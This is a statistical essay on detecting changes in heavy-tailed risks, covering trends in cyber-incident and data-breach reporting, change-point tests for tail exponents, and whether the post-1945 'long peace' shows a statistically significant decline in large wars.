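Because incidents are reported late, counts for the most recent years are too low. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) found that in the commercial database Advisen, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before the incident was entered. After correction for these delays, malicious incidents grew roughly exponentially over two decades, although the raw counts had fallen in the latest years. Aldasoro (2022) likewise noted that delays might partly explain an apparent slowdown in US cyber incidents after 2016. When Avanzi and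 colleagues restricted the data to eight states with consistent reporting rules and corrected for delays, the frequency of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

### Did data breaches become more frequent or larger?

Two studies of roughly the same decade reached different conclusions about size. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 publicly reported US data breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no trend in size or frequency. They also found no trend among the 214 breaches of at least 500,000 records. An industry report had presented a 282 percent rise in the total number of stolen records as alarming, but in simulations of their model, which has no trend, the total rose by at least that much in 17.6 percent of year-to-year changes.

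Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two databases, included other countries, and kept the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. They described the frequency of these breaches as stable but estimated that the tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37. A model with a falling exponent fitted significantly better than one with a constant exponent (P = 0.006), and allowing the maximum possible breach size to grow improved the fit further. In an exact power law, this fall would raise the share of these breaches exceeding ten million records from about 5 to 14 percent. With their estimated maximum breach size, the 2015 share is 10 percent.

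The studies tested different things. Edwards and colleagues modelled sizes with lognormal and related distributions and let the distribution's centre, but not its spread, change over time. This tests for a change in scale and could miss a tail that became heavier while typical breaches stayed the same size. They also chose between models with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, so adding a linear trend for the 781 malicious breaches would have required evidence equivalent to a P value below about 0.01. Their separate analysis of large breaches came closer to testing the tail, but it split the 214 events into 93 malicious and 121 negligent ones, too few in either group to detect a moderate change reliably.

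The larger sample in Wheatley and colleagues was almost big enough to detect a steady fall in the exponent from 0.57 to 0.37. With such a fall, the exponent would average about 0.52 in the first half of the period and 0.42 in the second. The planning formula requires about 345 events in each half to detect that difference, and they had about 310. But the formula assumes consistent data, and almost 40 percent of the breaches in their combined database had no recorded size. If the large breaches without a recorded size followed a different distribution, or if the chance of recording a size changed over time, the estimated trend in the exponent could be misleading. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) had earlier found a stable exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, even as losses grew rapidly until mid-2006.

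The frequency may also not have been stable. The trend fitted by Wheatley and colleagues starts at 5.4 large breaches a month in 2007 and must end near 7 to match the average of 6.3. That rise of more than a quarter is not significant (P = 0.13), but with their data a real rise of that size would reach significance only about a third of the time. Outside the United States, the increase was significant.

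Part of any increase may come from growing exposure. The same study found that a company's chance of a breach rises with its market value to the power 0.6, and that the size of the largest breaches rises with market value to roughly the power 0.66, at least for companies worth up to $10 billion. If every such company doubled in market value, breaches would be about 50 percent more frequent and the largest about 60 percent bigger, even if security at companies of a given size stayed the same. Dividing the number of breaches by the number of companies would not remove this effect.

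The rate can also be estimated from more incidents than the exponent can, because many records lack a size. The Advisen database has 53,317 malicious incidents, all of which count towards the overall rate, but the financial loss is known for only 2,476 of them. Eling and colleagues found clear growth in frequency but mixed results for the tail, with two databases showing different trends in the number of records lost in malicious incidents.

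The advantage is smaller when events cluster. In the data used by Wheatley and colleagues, the variance of the monthly number of US breaches of all sizes is 2.7 times its mean, whereas in a Poisson process the two are equal. Detecting a change in that rate could take up to 2.7 times as many events as the formula gives, depending on how much of the excess variance comes from clustering rather than a trend. For large breaches worldwide, the variance is only about 12 percent above the mean.

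### Testing both at once

An analyst who doesn't know whether the event rate or the tail exponent changed can test both together. In the standard model, the number of events carries no information about their sizes, so the two estimates are independent. The analyst divides each estimated change by its standard error, squares the results and adds them. If neither parameter has changed, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 5.99 about 5 percent of the time.

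When only one parameter has changed, the joint test needs about 23 percent more events than a test of that parameter alone. It helps most when both changes are real but too small to detect separately. If the rate and the exponent each give a P value of 0.07, the joint P value is about 0.04. If the two changes are equally detectable, the joint test needs about 40 percent fewer events than either separate test. It adds little for the large data breaches, where the trend in frequency is weak and the trend in the exponent is stronger. The joint P value there is about 0.008, close to the 0.006 for the exponent alone.

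A significant result from a joint test of the rate and exponent does not show whether the largest events became more common. Suppose the rate halved while the exponent fell from 0.5 to 0.4. With enough data the test would detect the change, but events at least 1,000 times the threshold would be about as frequent as before, and events at least a million times the threshold would be about twice as frequent.

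## How many more events are needed when the date of the change is unknown?

The sample sizes so far apply when the analyst fixed the date of the change before looking at the sizes of the events. If the analyst also has to find the date in the data, detecting a change in the middle of the record takes up to about 1.6 times as many events. If only the last tenth of the events follow the change, it takes up to about 3.6 times as many. More events are needed because, among many possible dates, a few will usually show a marked difference between "before" and "after" by chance.

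### Scanning every possible date

The first tests for a change in a tail exponent, from around 1990, required a known date. Betken, Giraudo and Kulik (2020), in *Change-point tests for the tail parameter*, explain how to test for a change without knowing the date. For each candidate date, the analyst takes the difference between the average log excess up to that date and the average for the whole record, and multiplies it by the share of the record up to that date. The analyst then keeps the largest result.

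Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, express the same idea as a cumulative sum. Take n events above a fixed threshold in order of date, with log excesses Y₁ to Yₙ and average Ȳ. After the k-th event, the statistic is

D(k) = [(Y₁ + … + Y_k) − (k/n)(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)] / (Ȳ√n)

The first sum is the total log excess so far, and the second term is what that total would be if log excess had built up evenly. D rises while events are larger than average and falls while they are smaller, and it starts and ends at zero. If the exponent fell at some date, D drifts down until then and back up afterwards, so its lowest point marks the likely date of the change. If the exponent rose, D drifts up first and then down, and the likely date is at its highest point.

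D also moves away from zero when nothing has changed. In a long stationary record, it behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path fixed at zero at both ends. Its standard deviation a fraction t of the way through the record is √(t(1 − t)), which is 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.3 at t = 0.9. An analyst who chose the midpoint in advance would check D only there and call the change significant if D were more than 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 from zero.

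The same cut-off is far too lenient for the largest value of D over all dates. The probability that a Brownian bridge strays further than x from zero at some point is close to 2e^(−2x²), which is 29 percent for x = 0.98. Fifty independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 92 percent of the time. The rate here is lower because neighbouring dates share nearly all their data. Kim and Lee use a cut-off of 1.35, obtained by simulation, to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5 percent. The cut-off is 1.22 at the 10 percent level and 1.60 at the 1 percent level. These values apply to a single test of a finished record. Repeating the test whenever a new event arrives would raise the false-alarm rate again.

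Kim and Lee's own version scans every observation in a time series, including those below the threshold, so it also responds to changes in how often observations cross the threshold. The version above isolates the exponent by using only the events over the threshold.

### What the search costs

Suppose the exponent changes by a factor of r after a fraction τ of the events. For a moderate change, the expected distance of D from zero at that date is about √n · τ(1 − τ) · ln r. To pass 1.35 there 80 percent of the time, the expected distance must exceed 1.35 by another 0.84 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

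n = [(1.35 + 0.84√(τ(1 − τ))) / (τ(1 − τ) ln r)]²

If the date is known, 1.96√(τ(1 − τ)) replaces 1.35 in the formula. For a change at the midpoint, the formula gives a total of about 50/(ln r)² events when the date is unknown and 31/(ln r)² when it is known, a ratio of 1.6. If only the last tenth of the events follow the change, the totals are 317/(ln r)² and 87/(ln r)², a ratio of 3.6.

| Exponent changes by a factor of | Change at midpoint, date known | Change at midpoint, date unknown | Change before last tenth, date known | Change before last tenth, date unknown |
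|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 190 | 305 | 530 | 1,930 |
| 1.75 | 100 | 160 | 280 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 65 | 105 | 180 | 660 |

These are totals for the whole record. At one large war every three and a half years, 305 events take almost 1,100 years to collect.

The multiples are somewhat high, because they require D to pass the cut-off at the true date, when passing it at a nearby date would also count. Allowing for this lowers them to about 1.2 and 2.7 in a very long record. But in shorter records the test is stricter than intended and so less likely to detect a real change, which makes the higher multiples safer for planning. When Kim and Lee applied the log-excess version of their test to the 50 largest of 1,000 simulated observations, it gave false alarms 2 to 3 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. *Long-term asset tail risks in developed and emerging markets* (2013) similarly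 finds that in finite samples, the correct cut-offs for such tests depend strongly on the tail itself, and proposes resampling the data to find them.

Recent changes are hardest to detect because D can't move far from zero near the end of the record, while the cut-off stays at 1.35. This limit is strictest when the tail becomes lighter. Suppose the last five of Clauset's 51 large wars had all barely crossed the threshold. Their log excesses would be about zero, the lightest possible tail, but D just before those wars would still be only 5/√51 = 0.70, about half the cut-off. For D to reach 1.35 at the date of the change, at least the last ten wars, or about 35 years' worth, would have to be this small. A test with a date fixed in advance would detect such a change with five.

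### Power when the largest observations are counted

Kim and Lee report power for a version of their test that ignores sizes and checks only whether the largest observations are spread evenly over time. They simulated series of 1,000 observations in which neighbouring values were correlated and the tail exponent of the underlying shocks fell from 3 to 1. The test detected the change in the following shares of simulations:

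| Largest observations counted | Change after 25% of the record | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 44% | 93% |
| 50 | 71% | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 84% | 99% | 82% |

With 3,000 observations, of which the test counted at least 75, power was 99 percent or more in every case.

Nearly all the largest observations fall in the heavy-tailed period, which is why the top row seems to contradict the rule that recent changes are hardest to detect. If the heavy-tailed period is the last quarter of the record, it contains all ten of these observations, whereas an even spread would put only 2.5 there. The statistic then reaches 7.5/√10 = 2.4, well above 1.35. If the heavy-tailed period is the last three-quarters, an even spread would put 7.5 of them there, so the statistic at the date of the change cannot exceed 2.5/√10 = 0.8.

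Reversing the order of a record does not affect this statistic, so the table's detection rates also apply to reversed records. If the tail became lighter after three-quarters of the record, the test would detect the change only about 6 percent of the time using the ten largest observations and about 71 percent using the fifty largest. A recent change to a heavier tail is therefore much easier to detect than a recent change to a lighter one.

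The simulated change is also very large, since a fall in the exponent from 3 to 1 makes a shock larger than 10 about thirty times as likely. Much of the statistical power comes from this jump in frequency, so the figures are little help in judging how well 50 wars would reveal a moderate change in the exponent alone.

Detecting a change is easier than dating it. With 50 observations, the typical error in the estimated date was about 5 percent of the record's length for a change at the midpoint and 15 percent for a change after the first quarter. For a record as long as Clauset's, these errors would be about 10 and 28 years.

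### Growing, rolling and split windows

Quintos and colleagues compare three tests for a change at an unknown date, all based on the Hill estimator. The recursive test starts with the early part of the record, adds one observation at a time, and compares each new estimate with the estimate for the whole record. The rolling test makes the same comparison using a fixed-length window that moves through the record. The sequential test splits the record at each possible date and compares the estimates on either side.

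The recursive test can detect a change to a heavier tail but tends to miss a change to a lighter one, because each estimate uses the largest tenth of the observations in its window rather than all those above a fixed threshold. Suppose 250 observations with an exponent of 1 are followed by 250 with an exponent of 4, all from exact power laws with the same minimum. On average, fewer than one of the 50 largest values in the full record comes from the second half. The estimate is therefore about 1 at both the midpoint and the end, and the test detects no change. If the order is reversed, the estimate is about 4 at the midpoint and falls towards 1 as more extreme observations arrive.

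Quintos and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the recursive statistic increases without limit if the tail became heavier but stays bounded if it became lighter, so a larger sample alone does not solve the problem. The rolling test avoids it because its window eventually excludes the old extremes.

They measured the power of all three tests on simulated series of 500 observations in which volatile periods cluster. For a change at the midpoint and a 5 percent significance level, the results were:

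| Exponent changes | Recursive | Rolling | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 1 | 94% | 55% | 0.2% |
| From 4 to 2 | 53% | 36% | 0% |
| From 1 to 4 | 27% | 55% | 0.3% |
| From 2 to 4 | 9% | 36% | 0.01% |

When the exponent doubled from 2 to 4, which would make the largest events far rarer, the recursive test detected the change barely more often than it raises false alarms. The sequential test is designed to detect changes in either direction but needs much longer records. Quintos and colleagues suggest running the recursive test twice, forwards to look for a heavier tail and backwards to look for a lighter one.

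In their data on Asian stock markets, the fall in Indonesia's exponent was significant when the date was fixed at July 1997. When the date was treated as unknown, the sequential test on the same 937 daily returns was not significant even at the 10 percent level. The recursive and rolling tests detected the fall and placed it in mid-August, about a month after Indonesia loosened its currency peg.

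A test can detect a large, sudden change in a much shorter series. When Betken and colleagues tested daily values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January to December 2008, they dated a change to one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

### General-purpose methods on simulated wars

Many statistical packages include change-point methods that can find any number of changes. These methods divide the record into segments, measure how well a simple model fits each one, and add a penalty for every extra segment. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, tested a wide range of these methods on simulated power laws before applying any to data on real wars.

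Their first test used 1,000 simulated records of 600 events each. The density exponent α was 2.05 for the first 300 events and 2.55 for the rest, so the tail exponent a rose from 1.05 to 1.55, a factor of 1.48. Most of the methods failed to detect that there was exactly one change, let alone when it occurred. One of the worst, which assumed normally distributed data, reported at least 50 changes in every record and stopped only because the software limited the number of changes.

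The cumulative sum of log excesses would, by the formula above, detect a change of this size in 600 events about 98 percent of the time, so the data contained plenty of information. Many of the methods failed because they test for changes in the mean or variance. The variance is infinite with these exponents, so a single giant event can look like the start of a new period.

The two best methods instead compare the whole distribution of sizes before and after each date, giving extra weight to the tail. Both use the search algorithm ED-PELT, but they choose the number of changes differently. One uses a penalty called mBIC, and the other, CROPS, tries a range of penalties. CROPS performed best, but only 32 percent of the changes it reported fell within eight events of the true one, compared with 17 percent for mBIC. Fagan and colleagues chose eight events to represent about three years of wars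 of all sizes.

Both methods also produced many false alarms. In records of 600 events with no change, mBIC reported at least one change about 45 percent of the time, whereas a significance test usually has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. CROPS reported three or more changes in about 63 percent of these records. Its selection rule does not allow it to report zero changes when the data look uniform.

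Fagan and colleagues therefore combine the two. If mBIC finds no change and CROPS finds more than two, they conclude that there was none. Otherwise, they accept the dates that both methods find and treat the rest as open to interpretation. This should remove many false alarms, but agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both use the same search algorithm on the same data. When Fagan and colleagues applied this rule to real wars, the results depended on the dataset and on whether deaths were adjusted for population.

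They also tried segments of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 events, with differences in α of 0.1 to 1. Both methods became more accurate as the segments lengthened. According to the power formulas, with 30 events on each side of the same rise in α from 1.05 to 1.55, a test at a known date would detect the change only a third of the time, and the cumulative sum would detect it about a quarter of the time at best. With 100 events on each side, the figures are about 79 and 70 percent.

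### Gradual changes

A tail could also change slowly, with no single date to find. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), the earlier version of the war study, notes that its methods do not consider the continuous decline of violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker has proposed.

de Haan and Zhou (2020), in *Trends in Extreme Value Indices*, offer a test for such trends. They divide the record into short windows and apply the Hill estimator to the largest values in each, which gives a series of local estimates of ξ, or 1/a. Adding these up over time produces a running total. If the exponent is constant, the total grows along a straight line, so the test measures its greatest departure from that line. Once scaled, this departure has the same Brownian-bridge distribution as D, with the same cut-off. Because each window has its own threshold,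 a change in the frequency of large values does not by itself bend the line.

Gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. If ξ doubles suddenly at the midpoint, halving the exponent, the running total departs from the straight line by up to one-sixth of its final value. If ξ rises steadily to the same end point, the greatest departure is only half as large. The test then needs up to four times as many tail observations to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

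In simulations with a 5 percent significance level, de Haan and Zhou's test detected steady changes this often:

| Exponent falls gradually | 200 largest of 5,000 | 100 largest of 5,000 | 100 largest of 2,000 | 50 largest of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.5 | 73% | 41% | 41% | 26% |
| From 1 to 0.33 | 97% | 74% | 76% | 46% |

The two middle columns are nearly the same, although one series is two and a half times as long as the other. Power depends on the number of observations in the tail, and the thousands of observations outside it add almost nothing. With 50 in the tail, about as many as there are large interstate wars on record, the test would detect a gradual halving of the exponent only about 26 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the test's power, because the false-alarm rate in that column was 7 percent.

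Power also depends on the window length. Widening each window from 5 to 8 percent of the record lowered the power to detect a gradual halving with 200 tail observations, from 73 to 56 percent, but raised the power to detect a change that rose and fell in a wave.

Such findings can be fragile even in long series, as stock-market data show. The test did not reject a constant exponent for daily losses on the S&P 500 from 1988 to 2012 (6,302 days), but it did for 1963 to 2012 (12,586 days). Losses on nearby days are related, which can cause false alarms, so de Haan and Zhou repeated the test using every second day. The result was not significant for the even days, and for the odd days it depended on how many large losses they included. They found no conclusive evidence of a change. But using half the days also halves the number of tail observations, so some loss of significance would be expected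 even if the change were real.

Li and Peng (2026) address this dependence in *Time-Varying Tails*. They begin with a common informal method, re-estimating the exponent in a moving window and looking for a trend. Using the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window of S&P 500 data from 1990 to 2026, they obtain exponents ranging from about 4.2 in the mid-2000s to 1.3 in 2020. Much of this movement may not be real, because overlapping windows share most of their data. One run of unusual losses therefore affects hundreds of successive estimates, and long swings can appear even when the exponent is constant.

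Changes in scale can also create a false trend. Li and Peng simulated 9,000 observations with a constant exponent of 4 and doubled their scale for a tenth of the record. A smoothed estimate that gives each date its own threshold rose to about 6.7 around the doubling, as if the tail had become lighter. Their estimator, which applies one threshold to each whole window, stayed between about 3.6 and 4.5.

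With this estimator, the exponent for the S&P 500 varies only between about 2.4 and 4.5. To judge whether that variation is real, Li and Peng draw a 90 percent confidence band for the whole path at once. The band extends 3.68 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.64 for a single date chosen in advance. It is wider because it has to cover every date, which is also why a change-point test needs a higher cut-off when the date is unknown. Li and Peng's formal test of stability gives a P value of 0.22, so the data are compatible with a constant exponent.

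Removing the market's swings in volatility with a standard financial model before testing changed the result. The exponent of what remained varied between about 3.2 and 7.1, and the test rejected stability (P ≤ 0.02). The model removed the clustering of large losses, which made a change in shape detectable. But the filtered data describe losses relative to the volatility at the time, so this change does not establish that the tail of the unfiltered losses shifted.

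Li and Peng based their estimates on about 200 tail observations from 9,179 trading days. It would take about 700 years to record 200 large interstate wars, and about 2,100 years to record 600, the number of events in each of Fagan and colleagues' simulated records. Volatility models also need frequent observations between the extremes, which a list of wars does not contain.

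## How long must the peace since 1945 last to show that war has declined?

The best-known estimate is that the post-war peace must last another 100 to 140 years from 2003 to be a statistically significant change. A direct comparison of large wars before and after 1940 implies a shorter wait, and by 2026 its result was close to the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Wars as large as the Second World War are so rare that almost five centuries would have to pass without one to show a decline.

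### What Gaddis meant by a "long peace"

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the four decades since the Second World War a "long peace". He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other despite many provocations. But as Spagat and colleagues point out, he also described those decades as full of devastating limited wars, civil violence and the largest build-up of weapons in history.

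Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett extended the claim in 2006, when they found that the worldwide risk of dying in battle had fallen since the war. Pinker later presented the long peace as part of a general decline in violence. The claim can therefore concern wars between great powers, large wars anywhere, or battle deaths per person, and how long the peace must last depends on which of these an analyst tests.

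The critics do not dispute that battle deaths fell, but they argue that with such a heavy tail, several decades could easily pass without a giant war even if the underlying process had not changed.

### Clauset's simulated histories

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested this argument on the 95 interstate wars of 1823 to 2003. It counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Between 1823 and 1939, 19 large wars began, or one every 6.2 years. Between 1940 and 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years.

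Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk never changed. In each one, he kept the actual starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 actual sizes, allowing repeats. About 62 percent of these histories contained a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. The period from 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began in 26 years, was less typical, but about 11 percent of the simulated histories had ten or more within 27 years.

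He then extended the simulations past 2003, with new wars starting at the historical average of one every 1.91 years. For comparison, he assumed that the real world would continue to have one large war every 12.8 years. The peace becomes statistically significant once 95 percent of the simulated histories have accumulated more large wars than the extrapolated real history. In Clauset's simplest model, that takes about 100 years, and the published range is 100 to 140 years. Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, the peace would become significant only a few decades earlier.

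### What the 100 to 140 years assume

In this forecast, "peace" means that large wars are less frequent, not that there is no third world war. It still includes a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths every 12.8 years.

Clauset's estimate also gives little weight to the quiet years before 2003. The simulations draw war sizes from the whole record, including those years, so the average simulated history has 24 large wars by 2003, the same as the real total. In the real record, the shortage of large wars after 1940 cancels the surplus before it. A count started in 2003 would take roughly 110 to 130 years to distinguish one large war every 12.8 years from the model's one every 7.6, which is close to Clauset's range.

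The extrapolation also assumes that the number of large wars will exactly match its expected average. If the rate really had halved, the number would exceed that average about half the time, so the chance of a significant result by the forecast date is only about even. Raising that chance to 80 percent in a one-sided comparison with the 19 earlier wars would require about 30 later ones. At one every 12.8 years, that would take about 380 years from 1940.

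The model uses only the dates and sizes of wars. Clauset told the magazine Nautilus that a richer model, with information on where wars were fought, who fought them and why, might shorten the wait.

### Comparing the two counts

A binomial test on the counts before and after 1940 is a simpler check. The later period covers 64 of the 181 years, or 35 percent. If the rate never changed, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars fell in that period is about 10 percent.

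The binomial figure is much lower than Clauset's 62 percent because his simulations count a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years, while the binomial test covers only the last 64. His figure suits someone who searched the record for a quiet period, and the binomial figure suits someone who had an independent reason to expect a change around 1940. The real situation is somewhere in between, because historians had good reasons to expect a change after the Second World War, but the date also follows the most violent period in the record, which makes almost any later period look peaceful.

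If large wars continued to occur once every 12.8 years, the binomial test would reach the one-sided 5 percent level around 2055. A two-sided test, which also allows for war having become more frequent, would reach it around 2130.

Clauset argues that the record rules out any dramatic change. But it only loosely limits how much the rate of large wars could have changed. Based on counts to 2003, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the change after 1940 runs from a fall of 86 percent to a rise of 33 percent. In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, Clauset says that nuclear weapons have evidently changed neither how often wars begin nor how large they become, which is a stronger conclusion than such a wide interval can support.

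### When the later count is zero

No war since 1945 has been as large as the Second World War. If such wars arrive at a rate of λ per year, the chance of none in T years is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in time T falls to 5 percent when λT equals ln 20, or about 3. We can therefore reject that rate at the 5 percent level only after a period without events about three times as long as the average gap it implies.

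Clauset's stationary model gives a 43 percent chance of at least one war that large in any 100 years, and an average of one every 161 years. Rejecting that rate would take about 480 years without such a war, until around 2425. If great-power wars used to occur once every 50 years, rejecting that rate would take 150 years without one, until around 2095.

The 81 years from 1945 to 2026 are weak evidence of a decline, even without a significance threshold. If such wars occur at a rate of one per 161 years, the chance of 81 years without one is 60 percent. At half that rate it is 78 percent, so the peace favours the halved rate by only about 1.3 to 1. Even the hypothesis that such wars have become impossible, which makes the peace certain, is favoured over the original rate by only about 1.7 to 1.

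These figures are calculated as if the old rate were known, but the estimate of that rate depends on the fitted tail. A single power law with a = 0.53 gives one war of this size every 217 years, which would lengthen the required peace to about 650 years. Clauset's rate is higher partly because he averages over many fits to resampled data, and the fits with heavier tails raise the average.

An analyst who did not extrapolate from smaller wars would have only one event in the 123 years from 1823 to 1945. For the binomial test to reach the 5 percent level, the quiet period would have to last 19 times as long as those 123 years, or more than 2,300 years.

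### How often great powers fought before 1945

Great-power wars are more frequent than wars the size of the Second World War, but how much more depends on the definition. The political scientist Joseph Nye counts ten general wars in about four centuries, each involving most of the major powers and many battle deaths. Most historians would count at least four of these as wars that reshaped the hierarchy of states: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two world wars.

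*The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) counts ten interstate wars since 1816 with a major power on each side, nine of which began before 1945. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* uses a similar list by the political scientist Jack Levy, which goes back to 1495 and contains 64 wars between great powers, all but one before 1945.

| Type of war | Average gap | Quiet years needed to reject that rate | Chance of 81 quiet years at that rate |
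|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the Second World War | 161 years | 480 | 60% |
| Reshaped the hierarchy of states (four in about 400 years) | 100 years | 300 | 44% |
| General war among major powers (ten in about 400 years) | 40 years | 120 | 13% |
| Major power on each side, 1816–1945 | 14 years | 43 | 0.4% |
| Great power on each side, 1495–1945 | 7 years | 21 | 0.001% |

The last two rows leave out the Korean War, in which China fought the United States, Britain and France. The Correlates of War project classes China as a major power from 1950, so by its rules there has been a major-power war since 1945. With Korea included, Siverson and Ward's list has nine wars in the 130 years to 1945 and one in the next 81, which gives a one-sided binomial P value of about 0.06. Without Korea, the P value is about 0.01, so whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on whether China counts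 as a major power in 1950.

The estimate also depends on where the historical record starts. In 1991, Levy used the past five centuries to estimate that the chance of no great-power war between 1945 and 1989 was about 0.005. But great-power wars had become much rarer long before 1945. On his list, 27 began between 1495 and 1599, 17 in the seventeenth century, 10 in the eighteenth and 5 in the nineteenth. The list counts some early conflicts as several wars (the Thirty Years' War as four), but the decline is too large to be explained by this alone. *The Past and Future of War* likewise puts the share of time that great powers spent fighting at 95 percent for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 percent for the eighteenth and 29 percent for 1815 to 1914. If the calculation uses only the eight wars on Levy's list that began between 1816 and 1945, the chance of 44 years without a great-power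 war rises from 0.005 to about 0.07.

Great-power wars became deadlier as they became rarer. Goldstein puts their toll at around 10,000 battle deaths a year in the sixteenth century, around 100,000 a year at the peaks of the next two centuries, and about two million a year in the world wars. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes a nineteenth-century writer who thought that wars had long been becoming less frequent and noted that Britain had just enjoyed nearly forty years of peace. It presents the passage as an early example of mistaking a lull for a trend. By Levy's count, great-power wars had in fact become less frequent, but the largest ones came later.

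Siverson and Ward suggest looking at pairs of countries. They date the long peace from the Berlin crisis of 1947 to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, and find that about a third of the peaceful years between pairs of major powers since 1816 belong to unbroken runs of 42 years. Such a peace is therefore not unusual for any one pair, though it is much less likely for every pair at once. There were 19.9 pairs on average between 1871 and 1913, compared with 11.8 between 1947 and 2000, so the earlier period had more opportunities for war. By that measure, Siverson and Ward consider the earlier peace more remarkable, although it includes the Russo-Japanese War.

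### Can a weak test support "no change"?

Spagat (2017) argues in *Pinker versus Taleb* that Cirillo and Taleb accepted a hypothesis merely because their tests did not reject it. They found that a stationary model fitted 2,000 years of conflicts and concluded that there was "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk".

Spagat compares this to flipping a coin 550 times. Suppose the coin is fair for the first 500 flips and gives 250 heads. Then something alters it, and it gives 35 heads in the last 50. A test of all 550 flips finds nothing unusual, but a test of the last 50 alone gives a P value of about 0.003. Researchers therefore have to compare the periods before and after 1945 to find out whether the risk of war changed.

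Clauset compared the wars up to the Second World War with those after it, as did the political scientist Bear Braumoeller in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to Spagat and colleagues, both fitted a separate power law to each period, found no significant difference in the exponents, and interpreted this as continuity. But Clauset acknowledges that the small number of wars lowers the power of his tests. A test on his 51 wars above the threshold can reliably detect only a change in the exponent by a factor of about 2.2 or more.

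As Spagat points out, the same data would not reject a hypothesis of decline either, but comparing likelihoods shows which hypothesis fits better. If the old rate was exactly one large war every 6.2 years, the five large wars of 1940 to 2003 are about 5.6 times as probable under a rate that halved in 1940 as under an unchanged rate. That is moderate evidence that large wars became less frequent, and considerably stronger than the 1.3 to 1 ratio for wars the size of the Second World War.

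Using deaths per person, Van Weezel (2020) estimated in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* a probability of at least 0.66 that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947. Clauset objects to dividing war sizes by world population when the question is whether the process that generates wars has changed. He argues that this amounts to assuming a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

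Cirillo and Taleb reply that the gaps between major conflicts are too long for a few peaceful decades to be evidence of a decline. *Forecasting* repeats this argument and compares belief in the long peace to the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, in which a shooter fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The argument is nearly right for the largest wars, but weaker for general wars among major powers, which occurred about once every 40 years. Going 81 years without such a war is about 2.8 times as likely if the rate has halved as it is if the rate has not changed.

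Clauset makes a narrower claim than Cirillo and Taleb. He says that his results cannot rule out a change since 1945, and he doubts that the process has always been stationary. His model gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. In the Nautilus interview, he argues that if the same process had operated throughout human history, such a war should already have happened, so the process must have changed more than 200 years ago. The model also cannot be extended to all of human history because world population only reached a billion around 1800.

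### Evidence about causes

Evidence other than the dates and sizes of wars also matters. Spagat imagines a losing sports team that hires a celebrated coach and several good players, then starts to win. Forecasting its next season from its results alone would be foolish.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker argues that the long peace is first of all a fact about the past, and that several kinds of evidence suggest it was more than luck. Wars between great powers and between developed states fell almost to zero. Territorial conquest nearly disappeared, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy declined, and developed states stopped planning for war with one another. He adds that scholars noticed many of these changes decades ago, so these explanations were not invented after an unusually long peace.

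Clauset accepts that substantial evidence supports mechanisms that reduce the risk of war, such as alliances, trade and democracy, but he argues that a forecast must also include mechanisms that raise it. Alliances can break up, democracies can become autocracies, and economic integration can provoke a nationalist backlash. Peace in Europe may also have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. In that case, Gaddis could be right about the great powers even if the worldwide rate of large wars had not changed.

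The causal evidence is strongest for particular countries. It gives good reason to think that France and Germany are less likely to fight than they were in 1910, but it is much less informative about how large a war would become if deterrence failed. Pinker himself notes that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst imaginable war has risen.

Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War taught the superpowers to keep their conflicts limited, after both sides had tried and failed to take the whole peninsula. If so, data on how individual wars escalate might reveal a change in the size of wars sooner than a count of the largest ones. Clauset and colleagues use such data to model escalation in civil wars, but they found too little information on the course of each interstate war to do the same.

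### Ukraine and the years since 2003

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war that easily passes Clauset's threshold of 26,625 battle deaths. If it is the only interstate war since 2003 to do so, there have been six large wars in the 87 years from 1940 to 2026, or one every 14.5 years on average. This is slightly less frequent than the pattern Clauset extrapolated.

The binomial comparison with the 19 earlier wars now gives:

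| Later period | Large wars | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1940–2021 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 1940–2022 | 6 | 0.055 |
| 1940–2026 | 6 | 0.04 |

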